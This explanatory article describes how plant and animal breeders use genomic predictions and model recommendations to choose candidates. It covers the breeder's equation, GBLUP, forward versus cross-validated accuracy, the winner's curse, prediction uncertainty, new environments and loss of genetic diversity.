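# Human Judgement and Model Recommendations in Breeding Decisions

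## How breeding teams choose candidates and where models enter

Breeders improve crops and livestock by mating chosen parents, raising many genetically different offspring, and keeping the few that look best. A wheat breeder may start with tens of thousands of plants and finish, about a decade later, with one variety that farmers can buy. Along the way, the breeding team makes a series of advancement decisions, choosing which candidates (plant lines, animals or planned crosses) go on to the next, more expensive stage of testing.

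Breeders used to choose candidates using pedigrees, trial records and what they could see. Many now also use genomic selection, in which a statistical model predicts candidates' values from DNA markers across the genome and breeders select on those predictions. The model learns from a training population, a set of candidates with both marker data and measured traits. Its prediction of a candidate's genetic merit for one trait is called the genomic estimated breeding value, or GEBV. Breeders often get this prediction before anyone has seen the candidate perform, and it is sometimes wrong. They therefore have to decide how far to follow it, and the sensible choice depends a good deal on what else they know.

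### One cohort of winter wheat

*Predicting Plant Breeder Decisions Across Multiple Selection Stages in a Wheat Breeding Program* (Michel, Löschenberger and colleagues, 2025) used records from Saatzucht Donau, an Austrian seed company that tested 4,976 winter wheat lines in yield trials between 2015 and 2019. The study repeatedly sampled 400 lines from each cohort, in proportions meant to match real programmes. In each sample, the breeder had moved 50 lines (12.5%) from preliminary to advanced trials and 10 of those 50 (20%) on to elite trials, so 2.5% of the sample passed both stages.

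Breeders reject many lines before the preliminary trial. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *How a New Wheat Cultivar is Developed*, breeders there make 600 to 900 crosses and grow the offspring for three years, partly under hard winters and deliberate infection with stem rust. They then plant 45,000 short rows, each from a single head of wheat, and harvest about 1,800 of them based on plant type and disease resistance, before measuring any yields.

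| Stage | Lines | Trial | What the breeder has in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | 400 | Unreplicated plots, often at one location | DNA markers, GEBVs, one plot yield, early disease scores, field impression |
| Advanced | 50 | Several locations | The same, plus yields from several environments, replicated disease tests and fuller quality tests |
| Elite | 10 | Several locations, a further year | The same, plus a second season of multi-location results |

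The Austrian breeder had GEBVs for five traits: grain yield, protein content, protein yield, dough strength and the severity of Fusarium head blight, a fungal disease of the ear. The models were trained on older, well-tested lines, so a new line's GEBV mostly reflects how its relatives performed. The preliminary-stage yield is measured on the line itself, but in only one plot in one season. Early quality data are also limited. Nebraska breeders run small-sample tests of flour protein and dough mixing before the first multi-location trial, and full milling and baking tests from then on.

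Breeders repeat trials because candidates' relative performance changes from one place or season to another, an effect called genotype-by-environment interaction. The best line at one station in a wet year may be ordinary elsewhere. Kansas Wheat describes a similar sequence of trials in Kansas, where lines move from unreplicated plots at one location to three locations, then to six with replication, and then to statewide trials, normally for three years. A Nebraska cultivar goes through more than 100 location-years of testing before release.

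The field impression is the hardest of these inputs to define. Breeders speak of the breeder's eye, a judgement that comes from seeing the candidates and knowing their ancestry and market. *Can We Teach Machines to Select Like a Plant Breeder?* (Michel, Löschenberger and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same Austrian programme, describes what goes into this judgement. Some of it is fairly objective, such as the timing of growth stages and the amount of disease. Some is a general impression, which the breeder compares with a mental picture of the ideal plant. The rest is knowledge of the breeding stock, the seed market and sometimes particular farmers. Franziska Löschenberger, who made the selections and co-wrote both papers, combined all this with the GEBVs without a written formula.

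Breeders see some things that have no counterpart in the marker data. *Integrating traditional knowledge with prompt-based foundation models in rice breeding* (Chen, 2026) recorded the selection criteria of experienced breeders in southern China and found that they included traits molecular studies had not characterised well. A model can't predict such traits unless someone has scored them in the training population.

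### What a wrong choice costs

Keeping a poor line costs more in later generations. Brennan and Martin (2006), in *Developing Cost Functions for a Wheat Breeding Program*, estimated the costs of a hypothetical Australian programme at 2005 prices, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. Average spending per line rose from $111 in the sixth generation, when formal yield trials begin, to $779 in the eighth and $6,486 in the tenth.

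Those averages overstate the cost of a single bad decision, because the trial runs whether or not the poor line is in it. Adding one more line cost $14 per site in the sixth generation and $37 per site in the ninth, or about $42 across the three sites of the earlier trials and $740 across the twenty sites of the later ones. The larger loss is probably the trial place that the poor line takes up. If the elite trials have room for ten lines and one of them is poor, an eleventh line that deserved testing is left out.

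A programme that discards a good line sees no immediate loss and may never discover the mistake, because it stops planting the line and collects no more data on it. If the next-best line is nearly as good, farmers will hardly notice. Otherwise, the breeder has to find that merit again in a new cross, and Nebraska's breeders put the minimum time from cross to cultivar at 12 years. *R&D and Investment*, from the British Society of Plant Breeders (BSPB), gives a range of six to 20 years across all crops and a cost of £800,000 to £1 million for each new variety. Mistakes in selection also affect later cohorts, because the lines that survive become their parents.

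### The breeder's equation

Breeders summarise the trade between time, effort and error in one formula:

R = (i × r × σ) / L

- R is the genetic gain per year, meaning the yearly improvement in average genetic merit.
- i is the selection intensity. It measures how far the selected candidates stand above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations of whatever the breeder selects on. Keeping the best 12.5% of a normally distributed cohort gives an i of about 1.65, and keeping the best 2.5% gives about 2.34.
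- r is the accuracy, the correlation between predicted and true genetic merit. Nobody observes true merit directly, so breeders have to estimate r too.
- σ is the standard deviation of true genetic merit among the candidates. If they are all alike, selection achieves nothing.
- L is the length of the breeding cycle in years, from one round of crossing to the next.

A hypothetical programme selects the best 12.5% of its lines as parents, with an accuracy of 0.5, a genetic standard deviation of 0.4 tonnes per hectare and a cycle of eight years. The gain is 1.65 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 8, or about 0.04 tonnes per hectare per year. If prediction from markers lets the programme cross again after five years, it will match that rate even if accuracy falls to 0.31, and any higher accuracy will give a faster gain. A breeder can therefore reasonably adopt a method that is wrong about individual lines more often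 than field trials are, if it shortens the cycle enough. But the equation describes the average of a selected group, so it is no reason to trust the rank of any particular line.

*Why and How to Switch to Genomic Selection* (Fugeray-Scarbel, Bastien and colleagues, 2021) sorts the arguments for adoption by the term each one affects. Genotyping candidates that breeders still test in the field raises r. Genotyping in place of field tests lets a programme screen more candidates, which raises i, or select before the trait appears, which shortens L. Marker data can also guide the choice of parents and so protect σ. The savings in time and money persuaded breeders first. Better accuracy alone was less persuasive, because breeders had to pay for genotyping on top of the trials. Phil Tailby, a wheat breeder at Limagrain, also credits marker-based methods with higher intensity, better accuracy and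 a shorter wait for the next generation in *LG Beowulf*, a publicity piece from his employer's LG Seeds brand.

Maize companies adopted genomic selection partly because they had moved to doubled haploids, as Jennings (2025) recounts in *The 'essence' of genomic selection*. Doubled haploids are plants made fully inbred in a single step by doubling one set of chromosomes. The older method took several generations of self-pollination, during which breeders could weed out poor plants. Without those generations, companies needed a fast way to cull large numbers of mostly useless lines, and genomic selection gave them one.

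Genomic selection doesn't always bring an advantage, though. *Integration of Genomic Selection into Winter-Type Bread Wheat Breeding Schemes* (Ben-Sadoun, Fugeray-Scarbel et al., 2021) compared simulated programmes with equal budgets, some of which replaced the first of two field selection steps with genomic selection. Genetic gain was about the same. Genomic selection produced more gain only when the simulated breeder also used the predictions to choose complementary parents, and the genomic schemes lost genetic diversity faster. Both kinds of programme ran on five-year cycles, so the simulation left out any benefit from a shorter cycle (L), which is much of the appeal of genomic selection.

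Genotyping cost still holds some wheat programmes back. *An Optimized 25K Wheat Genotyping Array for Genetic Mapping* (2019) put the price of genotyping a line in bulk at about that of one yield plot. At a stage where each line gets a single plot, genotyping therefore roughly doubles the cost per line. *Genomic prediction using a cost-effective mid-density SNP platform in spring wheat* (Gao, Dhillon and colleagues, 2026) still lists genotyping cost among the main obstacles to wide adoption.

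Prediction became attractive sooner in animal breeding than in crop breeding, partly because animals are harder to test. A breeder can sow nearly identical seed from one wheat line in twenty places, but a bull is a single animal. Because bulls produce no milk, dairy breeders used to wait for a bull's daughters to produce before they could judge him. Genomic prediction lets them estimate his merit at birth. In France, where breeders adopted it in 2009, it cut the cycle for males from five years to between two and two and a half, as Fugeray-Scarbel and colleagues report. Other traits, such as meat quality, can only be measured on a dead animal, so breeders test its siblings. Pedigree alone gives full siblings the same estimate, but breeders can use markers to distinguish between them. Breeding cycles range from about a year in broiler chickens to 10 or 11 years in horses, compared with eight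 to 10 years in wheat without doubled haploids.

### Measuring, predicting, recommending

People in the industry use the term "AI in breeding" for at least three jobs. A model can measure a trait from images, such as plant height from a drone photograph. It can predict merit, for instance by calculating a genomic estimated breeding value (GEBV). Or it can recommend a choice, such as which lines to keep or which parents to cross.

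Measuring traits from images is becoming more common, but scoring by hand is still normal in much of the public sector. In *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI*, written for the research network CGIAR, Jawoo Koo of the International Food Policy Research Institute describes trait measurement as still largely manual and expects CGIAR's breeders to have image models "soon". *Teaching Machines to Read Plants* (Hein, 2026) similarly describes breeders as only "beginning" to shorten selection with imaging. In Seed World's *AI is Changing The Way Breeders Make Decisions*, US Department of Agriculture geneticist Jacob Washburn explains that even identifying plots in a field and tracking them over time takes a lot of human work in public programmes.

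Prediction is the most established of these uses. Jennings describes genomic selection as common in both crop and animal programmes, and commercial models now use other data as well as genetic markers. *How AI is helping predict hybrid corn performance before planting*, published by the seed company Syngenta in July 2026, describes a deployed model called Pyrgos. By the company's own account, Pyrgos combines a maize hybrid's genetics with weather, soil and farming practice to forecast, for example, whether a hybrid from Brazil would do well in Thailand. Syngenta says it trained the model on more than a decade of its own trials, covering over a million hybrids.

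Recommendation systems are newer. BeanGPT suggests crosses for dry beans using trial, genetic and weather data and four decades of breeding notes. Its developer, Mohsen Yoosefzadeh Najafabadi, says in the University of Guelph's *Meet the First Beans Designed with Help From AI* (2026) that it narrows tens of thousands of possible crosses to a few hundred. Ontario's bean growers already use it, and the first bean bred with its help may reach the market within a few years. In September 2026, a team at China Agricultural University launched Shennong Breeding Studio, which helps researchers choose parents and evaluate lines. But the company head Guo Feifei said in Xinhua's *从“看苗”到“算苗”，AI如何辅助育种？* (2026) that AI breeding in China was at an early trial stage. Michel and colleagues studied their wheat recommender using past breeding decisions, and they want it to remain a support tool.

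A breeder who receives five GEBVs still has to decide how much protein to give up for yield, whereas a recommendation already includes that trade-off. In the wheat study, the model inferred the trade-off from the breeder's earlier choices, so a breeder who follows the list is partly following her own past priorities, even if the market has since changed.

### Who actually decides

The terms for over-reliance come from research on pilots and other users of automated aids, not from research on breeding. The examples here are invented, except for the wheat scheme.

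A decision process has a human in the loop if a person must make or approve the decision that a model informs. In one scheme from Michel and colleagues, the model recommends 60 of 480 wheat lines, the breeder accepts or rejects each one, and the model is retrained on those decisions before it recommends lines again. They tested the scheme on old records, using the breeder's past decisions in place of live ones.

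Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and to discount evidence against it. If a line has a high GEBV for yield but does poorly in a single unreplicated plot, a breeder may reasonably side with the GEBV, because one such plot is weak evidence. The breeder's choice starts to look like bias if they also explain away poor plots at three more sites, or if they blame the soil for every bad plot of a highly ranked line while taking every good one as confirmation of its rank.

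The bias can lead to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as advancing a recommended line although its row in the disease nursery is visibly infected. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. If a new strain of rust arrives this season, too late to appear in the training data, the line ranked 200th of 400 might resist it and stay green among diseased plots, but nobody would go to look because the line isn't on the recommended list. Michel and colleagues concluded that with their scheme there appeared to be "no need to look at the whole array" of candidates, especially in preliminary trials. Recommenders are meant to save breeders this work, but breeders can then miss good lines that the system ranked too low.

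Keeping a person in the loop settles who has formal authority to sign the advancement list, but real influence belongs to whoever's judgement changes the outcome. The maize researcher Wang Fengge told Xinhua that AI should narrow the range of material and leave the final choice open. That role can be a large one. If a model narrows 400 lines to 60 and the breeder picks 50 of those, she signs for the whole cohort, but the model has made 340 of the 350 rejections. With BeanGPT, the model's share of rejections is even larger unless someone samples the crosses it left out.

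Some of a model's apparent influence comes from the people who chose its training population and decided which traits to predict. A model can also have influence without recommending anything. At Saatzucht Donau, the breeder made every selection herself between 2015 and 2019, but the GEBVs were still central to her choices.

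## How a genomic ranking is made and how often it is wrong

Many genomic rankings come from genomic best linear unbiased prediction, or GBLUP. It predicts a candidate's merit from the performance of its relatives, using DNA markers to work out how closely related they are. The arithmetic is easy to follow by hand with one or two relatives, and it explains several of the ways rankings go wrong.

### From training population to ranked list

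*Integrating genomic predictions into an applied Central European wheat breeding program* (Thomsen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied GBLUP to winter wheat from the German company W. von Borries-Eckendorf. The company tests about 2,500 lines a year in mostly unreplicated plots at one location. About 500 lines go on to yield trials at up to four locations the next year, and about 75 to trials at twelve locations the year after. Between 2019 and 2023, the trials covered 13,773 lines and nearly 57,000 plots.

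The analyst first reduces each line's plot results to one value per trait, after adjusting for differences between fields, seasons and trial blocks. The next step needs marker data, which Thomsen and colleagues had for 6,228 of the lines. They used 6,498 markers, which are places in the genome where lines carry different DNA variants. From these they calculated a relationship matrix, G, a table with a row and a column for every line. Each entry measures how similar two lines are across all the markers, compared with an average pair.

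The model for each line is then:

y = μ + g + ε, with g ~ N(0, σ²g G)

- y is the line's trial value for one trait.
- μ is the average of all the lines.
- g is the line's genetic merit, as a deviation from that average.
- ε is everything else, such as soil differences and measurement error.
- The second expression is an assumption about the merits of all the lines together. They follow a normal distribution with genetic variance σ²g, and lines with similar markers tend to have similar merit.

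For a candidate without trial data, the model gives:

GEBV = c (G + λI)⁻¹ (y − μ)

Here y is the vector of trial values for the training population, G is the matrix of relationships among those lines, and c is the row of relationships between the candidate and each of them. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance of ε divided by the genetic variance, so noisy trials make λ large.

Suppose the training population is a single line that yielded 1.0 tonne per hectare above average. Heritability, the share of the variation in measured values that is genetic, is one third, so λ is 2. The line's relationship with itself is 1 and its relationship with the candidate is 0.5, so the candidate's GEBV is 0.5 × 1/(1 + 2) × 1.0, or about 0.17 tonnes per hectare. The formula divides the line's yield advantage by three because the plot was noisy, and halves it because the candidate is only partly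 like the line. A real model does the same with thousands of relatives at once. A candidate with no close relatives in the training population gets a GEBV near zero, which puts it in the middle of the list however good it really is.

The breeder then sorts the candidates by GEBV, or by some combination of GEBVs if several traits matter.

More elaborate models often do no better. Thomsen and colleagues compared GBLUP, which treats every marker as equally likely to matter, with BayesB, which allows a few markers to have large effects. BayesB was consistently better at only one of the three trial stages. *Predicting enviromically adapted varieties with big data* (Gogna, Kamali and colleagues, 2026) combined trials of 13,285 European wheat lines and hybrids and tested neural networks. For the average yield of lines, a network scored 0.68 and a GBLUP model 0.70. The network kept improving with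 more varied training data, while GBLUP levelled off, so neural networks may overtake GBLUP in programmes that pool their records.

### Accuracy and predictive ability

Accuracy, the r in the breeder's equation, is a correlation with true genetic merit, which nobody can observe. Yan, Tinker and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical Unification and Practical Integration of Conventional Methods and Genomic Selection*, argue that true merit has to mean performance across all the environments a breeder is selecting for, since yield at one site in one year is a poor stand-in. What analysts can calculate is predictive ability, the correlation between predictions and measured performance. Papers often call this "accuracy" too, but it is usually lower, because the measurements themselves contain errors. The usual conversion, which *Genomic selection models substantially improve the accuracy of genetic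 merit predictions* applies to farmed rainbow trout, is:

accuracy = predictive ability / √h²

where h² is the heritability of the measured values. For yield in the German programme, heritability was 0.82 in the last trial stage and 0.33 in the first. A model with an accuracy of 0.52 would therefore have a predictive ability of 0.47 against the late trials and only 0.30 against the early ones, with no change in the predictions. Published figures from two programmes are hard to compare unless the reader knows how good the trials were.

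The conversion also assumes that errors in the predictions are unrelated to errors in the measurements, which is often untrue in ordinary cross-validation. In the fivefold version, the analyst splits the lines at random into five groups, hides the trial values of one group, predicts them from the other four, and repeats this for each group. The hidden lines have usually grown in the same fields and seasons as the lines used to predict them. Forward prediction is harder, because the analyst trains the model on earlier years and tests it on a later one. Thomsen and colleagues did both, using 2023 as the later year:

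| Trait | Early trials: cross-validation | Early trials: forward | Middle trials: cross-validation | Middle trials: forward | Late trials: cross-validation | Late trials: forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain yield | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Plant height | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Protein content | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Yellow rust resistance | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

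The figure for early-stage yield fell by half. Those lines grew at one location in one season, and weather that suited a line probably suited its relatives too. A model trained on some of the relatives learns this shared effect, and cross-validation counts it as successful prediction. Late-stage yield was averaged over twelve locations, and its figure barely changed. The early-stage yield model was much worse than the late-stage one in a new year, but a breeder who read only the cross-validated figures would think it was better.

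A strict forward test can also cover several future years. *Prediction of Australian wheat genotype by environment interactions and mega-environments* describes one that fits models to all trials before 2020, predicts those from 2020 to 2023, and then moves the cut-off forward one year at a time.

Thomsen and colleagues' best forward correlation for yield was 0.47, for 79 late-stage lines tested in 2023. They trained that model on middle- and late-stage trials from earlier years. Dividing by the square root of 0.82 gives an accuracy of about 0.52. Similarly, the accuracy of a single early-stage plot is the square root of 0.33, or about 0.57. Marker data alone were therefore almost as good a guide to yield as one such plot, and a breeder can have them before sowing the line. That is a success for a trait as complex as yield. The estimate is rough, though, because with only 79 lines the 95%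 confidence interval around 0.47 runs from about 0.28 to 0.63. Those lines had also survived two rounds of selection, which narrows the differences between them and tends to lower the correlation.

Larger training populations did not always improve predictions. In another test, a model trained on 1,696 middle-stage lines predicted the yields of late-stage lines with a predictive ability of 0.41, compared with 0.19 for a model trained on 5,475 early-stage lines. Adding the early-stage lines to the middle-stage lines lowered predictive ability from 0.41 to 0.33. For plant height, which breeders can measure fairly well even from a single plot, the combined set was slightly better than either alone. Thomsen and colleagues suggest adding early-stage data when its heritability is above about 0.5.

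Forward prediction works well for some traits. *Genomic prediction of wild-derived powdery mildew resistance for strawberry* reports a predictive ability of 0.56 for leaf mildew on new plants in a greenhouse trial, with none of that trial's scores in the training data. Scores from the original field trial correlated with the greenhouse scores at 0.58, so the marker predictions were about as informative as field scores.

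### What the top of the list contains

A genomic ranking with an accuracy of 0.5 places many lines near the top that don't belong there. Suppose a breeder ranks 400 lines by GEBV and keeps the top 40, and that true merit and predictions both follow a normal distribution.

| | Random choice | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen lines that belong to the true top tenth | 10% | 32% | 47% |
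| True top-tenth lines that the breeder misses | 90% | 68% | 53% |
| Chosen lines that are worse than the cohort average | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| Average merit of the chosen lines, in standard deviations above the cohort average | 0 | 0.88 | 1.23 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, about 13 of the 40 chosen lines are among the 40 best, and the breeder has discarded the other 27 of the best. Six or seven of the chosen lines are below average. Even the top-ranked line has only about a 60% chance of belonging to the true top tenth.

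The selected lines still do well as a group. Their average merit is half the 1.75 standard deviations that a perfect ranking would give. With a genetic standard deviation of 0.4 tonnes per hectare, they beat the cohort average by about 0.35 tonnes per hectare. Genomic selection can therefore improve a breeding population steadily even though most of the lines it ranks in the top tenth don't belong there.

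### The winner's curse and inflated predictions

Candidates reach the top of a list partly through merit and partly through favourable errors, so their later performance tends to be worse than expected. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The effect is severe when candidates are ranked on raw data. If heritability is one third and a line yields 1.0 tonne above average in one plot, its expected advantage in the next trial is only about 0.33 tonnes.

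GBLUP is meant to remove the problem by shrinking its predictions, as in the example with a single relative. Junqueira, Yokoo and Cardoso (2026), in *Derivation of prediction error variance for non-genotyped individuals in genomic selection*, use the property behind this, that the covariance between true and predicted merit equals the variance of the predictions. The property holds only if the model and its variances are right. A plot of true merit against GEBV would then have a slope of 1, so a line with a GEBV of +0.5 would be worth +0.5 on average, even at the top of the list.

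Breeders can check the slope once they have measured the candidates' performance. In the trout study, the analysts left out all data on fish hatched from 2016 onwards, predicted the merit of 562 fish from the 2016 hatch, and then regressed the fish's adjusted measurements on those predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are inflated, or too spread out. With a slope of 0.8, a predicted advantage of 1.0 tonne per hectare corresponds to an expected advantage of 0.8 tonnes.

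This inflation doesn't change the order of the list if it affects every candidate equally, but it can mislead breeders who compare candidates with different kinds of evidence. Suppose a young dairy bull has a genomic prediction of +900 kg of milk, and an older bull has a well-supported value of +800 kg from his daughters' records. If the slope for young bulls is 0.8, the young bull's prediction shrinks to +720 kg and the older bull is the better choice. *Level-biases in estimated breeding values* notes that inflation matters less to dairy programmes that choose only among young bulls, but that they still have to watch for level bias, which shifts a whole group up or down. This happens, for instance, when a model overpredicts genotyped animals relative to ungenotyped ones.

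Dairy records can inflate a model's predictions. Farmers may give their most valuable cows better feed and care, and the model then attributes the extra milk to the cows' genes. *Inclusion of cow records in genomic evaluations and impact on bias* compared predictions with and without the cows' own records. Adding the records systematically raised elite cows' predictions for milk yield but made no real difference for somatic cell count, a measure of udder health. Preferential treatment is the most obvious explanation, though the study could not rule out that the model without the records somewhat underestimated the elite cows. The paper also cites work by Wiggans and colleagues on Holstein bulls, in which adding unadjusted cow records lowered the slope of the bulls' later progeny-test values on their earlier GEBVs, meaning that the predictions for young bulls became more inflated.

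Selection causes further bias, because programmes that cull young bulls on their GEBVs later have no daughter records for those bulls. Patry and Ducrocq (2011) discuss this problem in *Accounting for genomic pre-selection in national BLUP evaluations in dairy cattle*.

### The uncertainty that a rank leaves out

Every GEBV has a prediction error variance (PEV), the variance of the difference between true and predicted merit. For an unbiased model it is tied directly to accuracy:

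PEV = σ²g × (1 − accuracy²)

If the genetic standard deviation is 0.4 tonnes per hectare and the accuracy is 0.5, the prediction error variance (PEV) is 0.16 × 0.75, or 0.12. Its square root, about 0.35 tonnes per hectare, is the typical error in a genomic estimated breeding value (GEBV).

A list of ranks doesn't show how large the differences between lines are compared with the prediction error. In the cohort of 400 lines, the predicted difference between the 40th and 41st averages about 3 kg per hectare, while each prediction has a typical error of about 350 kg. A breeder who keeps the 40th line and discards the 41st is relying on a difference too small to show which is better. Even the 1st line is worse than the 40th about a quarter of the time, if their errors are independent.

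PEV also differs between candidates, so breeders may have reason to treat two lines with the same GEBV differently. A line with many close relatives in the training population has a small PEV, and its GEBV is probably close to its true breeding value. A line from an unusual cross may have the same GEBV but a much larger PEV, so it is more likely to be either very good or very bad. If the next step is a cheap trial, the second line may be the better one to test. Adding a line's own field results will reduce the uncertainty in its GEBV.

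Prediction error variance (PEV) can be calculated before new candidates are measured. Junqueira and colleagues derive it from relationships and variances alone, so a programme can work out in advance which animals are most worth genotyping. This is useful when few animals have been genotyped, as in one Brazilian Angus programme that has genotyped only 9.4% of the cattle it has measured.

But PEV is calculated from the model, so it doesn't account for effects the model leaves out, such as the effect of a new season. Reported reliabilities, which express the same information as a squared accuracy, can also be too high. *Correcting overestimation of approximate traditional reliabilities with herd-sire interactions* (Tabet, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) addresses one such case, in which farmers use young genomic bulls in only a few herds.

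Fritsche-Neto, Resende and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-based breeding*, therefore want breeders to look at uncertainty as well as accuracy. They recommend Bayesian credible intervals, which come from the model's probability distribution, and bootstrapping, which refits the model to many resamples of the data to see how much the predictions change. *Integrating Envirotyping and Phenomics for AI-Enabled Multi-Environment Genomic Prediction in Crop Breeding* (2026), a review of recent crop studies, also calls for routine reporting of uncertainty.

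Neither kind of interval is necessarily calibrated, so intervals labelled 90% may not contain the real value 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a way of getting calibrated intervals from almost any model. The analyst sets aside some data, measures the model's prediction errors on them, and finds the error size that, say, 90% of those predictions stay within. The interval for each new prediction extends that far above and below it. Researchers in fields close to breeding have recently used this method. For example, *Smart sensing-enabled risk-aware nitrogen prescriptions via conformal profit bounds for precision agriculture* applies it to crop yields to choose fertiliser rates.

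*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* explains that the guarantee needs old and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have arrived in any order. A breeder predicting next year's yields from this year's trials can't count on that. The guarantee is also an average over all candidates, so 90% intervals can fail much more than 10% of the time among the top-ranked lines the breeder cares about, where favourable errors collect. Conformal intervals would be useful in breeding, but programmes would have to check them on later years and separately for the lines they select.

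### New seasons and new places

Fritsche-Neto and colleagues consider predictions reliable only within the range of genetics and environments in the training data, but breeders go outside that range whenever they select for a future season.

The largest public test comes from Genomes to Fields, a North American network of maize trials. *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams received data on 4,683 hybrids from 2014 to 2021 and had to predict the 2022 yields of 548 hybrids in 26 environments. The project had previously tested only 8% of those 548 hybrids. Of the 128 teams that registered, 30 submitted predictions.

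The winning team, from the seed company Corteva, had a correlation of 0.631 between predicted and measured yields across all environments, but an average of only 0.357 within a single environment. The first figure mostly reflects the difference between high-yielding and low-yielding sites, so a breeder choosing among hybrids needs the second. Most of the top ten teams did worse on it than the winner. The team in second place used no marker data. It did well because the organisers scored the size of the errors in tonnes per hectare, and yields differed much more between environments than between hybrids. Washburn and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would probably be of little use to a breeder. For the next contest, on the 2024 season, the organisers ranked entries by their average correlation across locations (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026, *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype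 by environment prediction competition*).

A correlation of 0.357 understates the winner's accuracy, because the yields themselves were noisy. According to *LSTM-attention-guided graph neural networks for integrated genotype–Environment modeling in maize yield prediction*, repeated measurements of the same hybrid in the same environment had a median standard deviation of 0.93 tonnes per hectare. But the teams had an advantage over breeders, because the organisers gave them the weather for the 2022 season. The winner's last improvement came from averaging its complex model with a basic GBLUP, which raised the within-environment correlation from about 0.26 to 0.357.

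Weather data improve predictions less in new environments. When Gogna and colleagues predicted new wheat hybrids in environments where other hybrids had already grown, a model with weather data and genotype-by-environment interaction improved predictive ability by up to 23%. In environments absent from the training data, the improvement was 3%, from 0.31 to 0.32. They also found that environments with similar patterns of interaction grouped more by year than by location. This makes it harder for breeders to use these patterns, because they can't know next year's weather when they choose varieties for a location.

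Part of this problem comes from the crop itself, and no model will remove it. Yan and colleagues tabulated yields from official oat trials in Quebec, with about 45 varieties a year. The correlation between yields at Saint-Hyacinthe and Causapscal was −0.36 in 2016 and +0.61 in 2018. In 2016, varieties that did well at one site tended to do badly at the other, so even a perfect prediction for Saint-Hyacinthe would have misled a grower near Causapscal. Results at Saint-Hyacinthe and Ottawa agreed to some extent in all six years. Yan and colleagues recommend grouping places where the same pattern recurs and building a separate model for each group. This deals with the repeatable part of the interaction between variety and environment, but breeders still need trials in several places and years for the rest.

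### Candidates unlike the training population

Gogna and colleagues also tested how well models predict candidates less closely related to the training population, using data from seven series of trials. In ordinary cross-validation, lines from the same series appeared in both the training and the test data. When they kept the series apart, the average genetic distance between training and test lines rose by up to 17% (24% for hybrids), and predictive ability halved, even with training populations of similar size. The series also ran in different environments, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a breeder might well have expected a model trained on one series to work on another, because these were mostly elite wheats from the same part of Europe.

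Within one company's programme the problem can be small. Thomsen and colleagues found almost the same average genetic distance between all their training and test sets, and relatedness explained only about 5% of the variation in predictive ability. The problem grows when a breeder brings in something new, such as a gene-bank landrace with useful disease resistance. GBLUP pulls the GEBVs of poorly represented candidates towards the average, so the best of them may never rank near the top. Breeders who want such material have to reserve trial places for it, or test enough of its relatives to represent it in the training population.

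### Traits outside the model

Soybean breeding in Canada shows that a ranking on only two traits can be useful but has limits. *The SoyaGen Project* (Belzile, Jean and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 350 lines that predicted the average yield and maturity of the offspring from more than 60,000 possible crosses. The researchers checked it against 101 crosses that breeders had already made. They called a cross superior if at least one of its descendants had reached registration trials or the market. The model had predicted above-average yield for their maturity in 20 of the 22 superior crosses. Breeders had eliminated more than 96% of the crosses with below-average predictions.

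Those figures imply that more than 50 of the 101 crosses had below-average predictions and that only two of these succeeded. Of the 50 or fewer with above-average predictions, 20 succeeded. This suggests that the breeders could have skipped about half of their crosses and lost only two successful ones.

However, the check relies on past breeding decisions, not a new trial of the offspring. A cross counted as a success if breeders kept lines from it, and breeders can keep the wrong lines. If they favoured the same kinds of lines that the model ranks highly, such as offspring of well-known high-yielding parents, the agreement would overstate the model's accuracy. The breeders did have field results when they made their choices, so the agreement is still some evidence that the predictions are useful. It supports using the model to remove poor crosses more than to pick the single best one.

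Belzile and colleagues prefer the same use. They warn that crosses chosen only for predicted yield and maturity might not combine well with other traits a variety needs. One such trait, from the same project, is resistance to Phytophthora root rot. A survey of 295 pathogen samples collected from Canadian fields in 2018 and 2019 found that 98% could overcome the widely used resistance gene *Rps1a* and 86% could overcome another, *Rps1c*. A cross might have an excellent predicted yield and still produce varieties whose only resistance no longer works, so someone has to bring knowledge of the pathogens in farmers' fields to the decision.

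### Diversity lost from one cycle to the next

A GEBV estimates a candidate's current breeding value, but not what the breeding population loses when other candidates are discarded. Close relatives share most of their markers and so tend to get similar GEBVs, so the top of a list often contains several members of the same few families. If breeders cross only the top-ranked candidates, each cycle starts with fewer versions of each gene. This reduces the genetic standard deviation, σ in the breeder's equation, and therefore later gains.

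Geneticists measure how narrow a population is by its effective size, Ne, the number of randomly mating individuals that would lose diversity at the same rate. A population loses about 1/(2Ne) of its genetic variation per generation by chance alone. In the German wheat programme, Thomsen and colleagues estimated an effective size of about 46 for a set of 6,209 lines. At that size, a population would lose about 1.1% of its variation per generation, or 10% over ten generations. If selection on GEBVs reduced the effective size to 20, the loss over ten generations would be about 22%.

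Faster breeding also increases the loss per year. *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements* (Jonas and de Koning, 2015) cites projections that genomic selection would cut the generation interval in dairy cattle from five or six years to about 1.5. The actual reduction for French males was smaller, but it at least halved their generation interval. Even if inbreeding per generation stayed the same, that would at least double the inbreeding that accumulates through males each year. Jonas and de Koning describe two ways of using the predictions. In a "turbo" scheme, breeders choose bulls on GEBVs alone, which brings fast gains but requires them to monitor and manage inbreeding. In a pre-selection scheme, they use GEBVs to decide which young bulls to test through their daughters, which is slower and leaves the existing programme largely unchanged.

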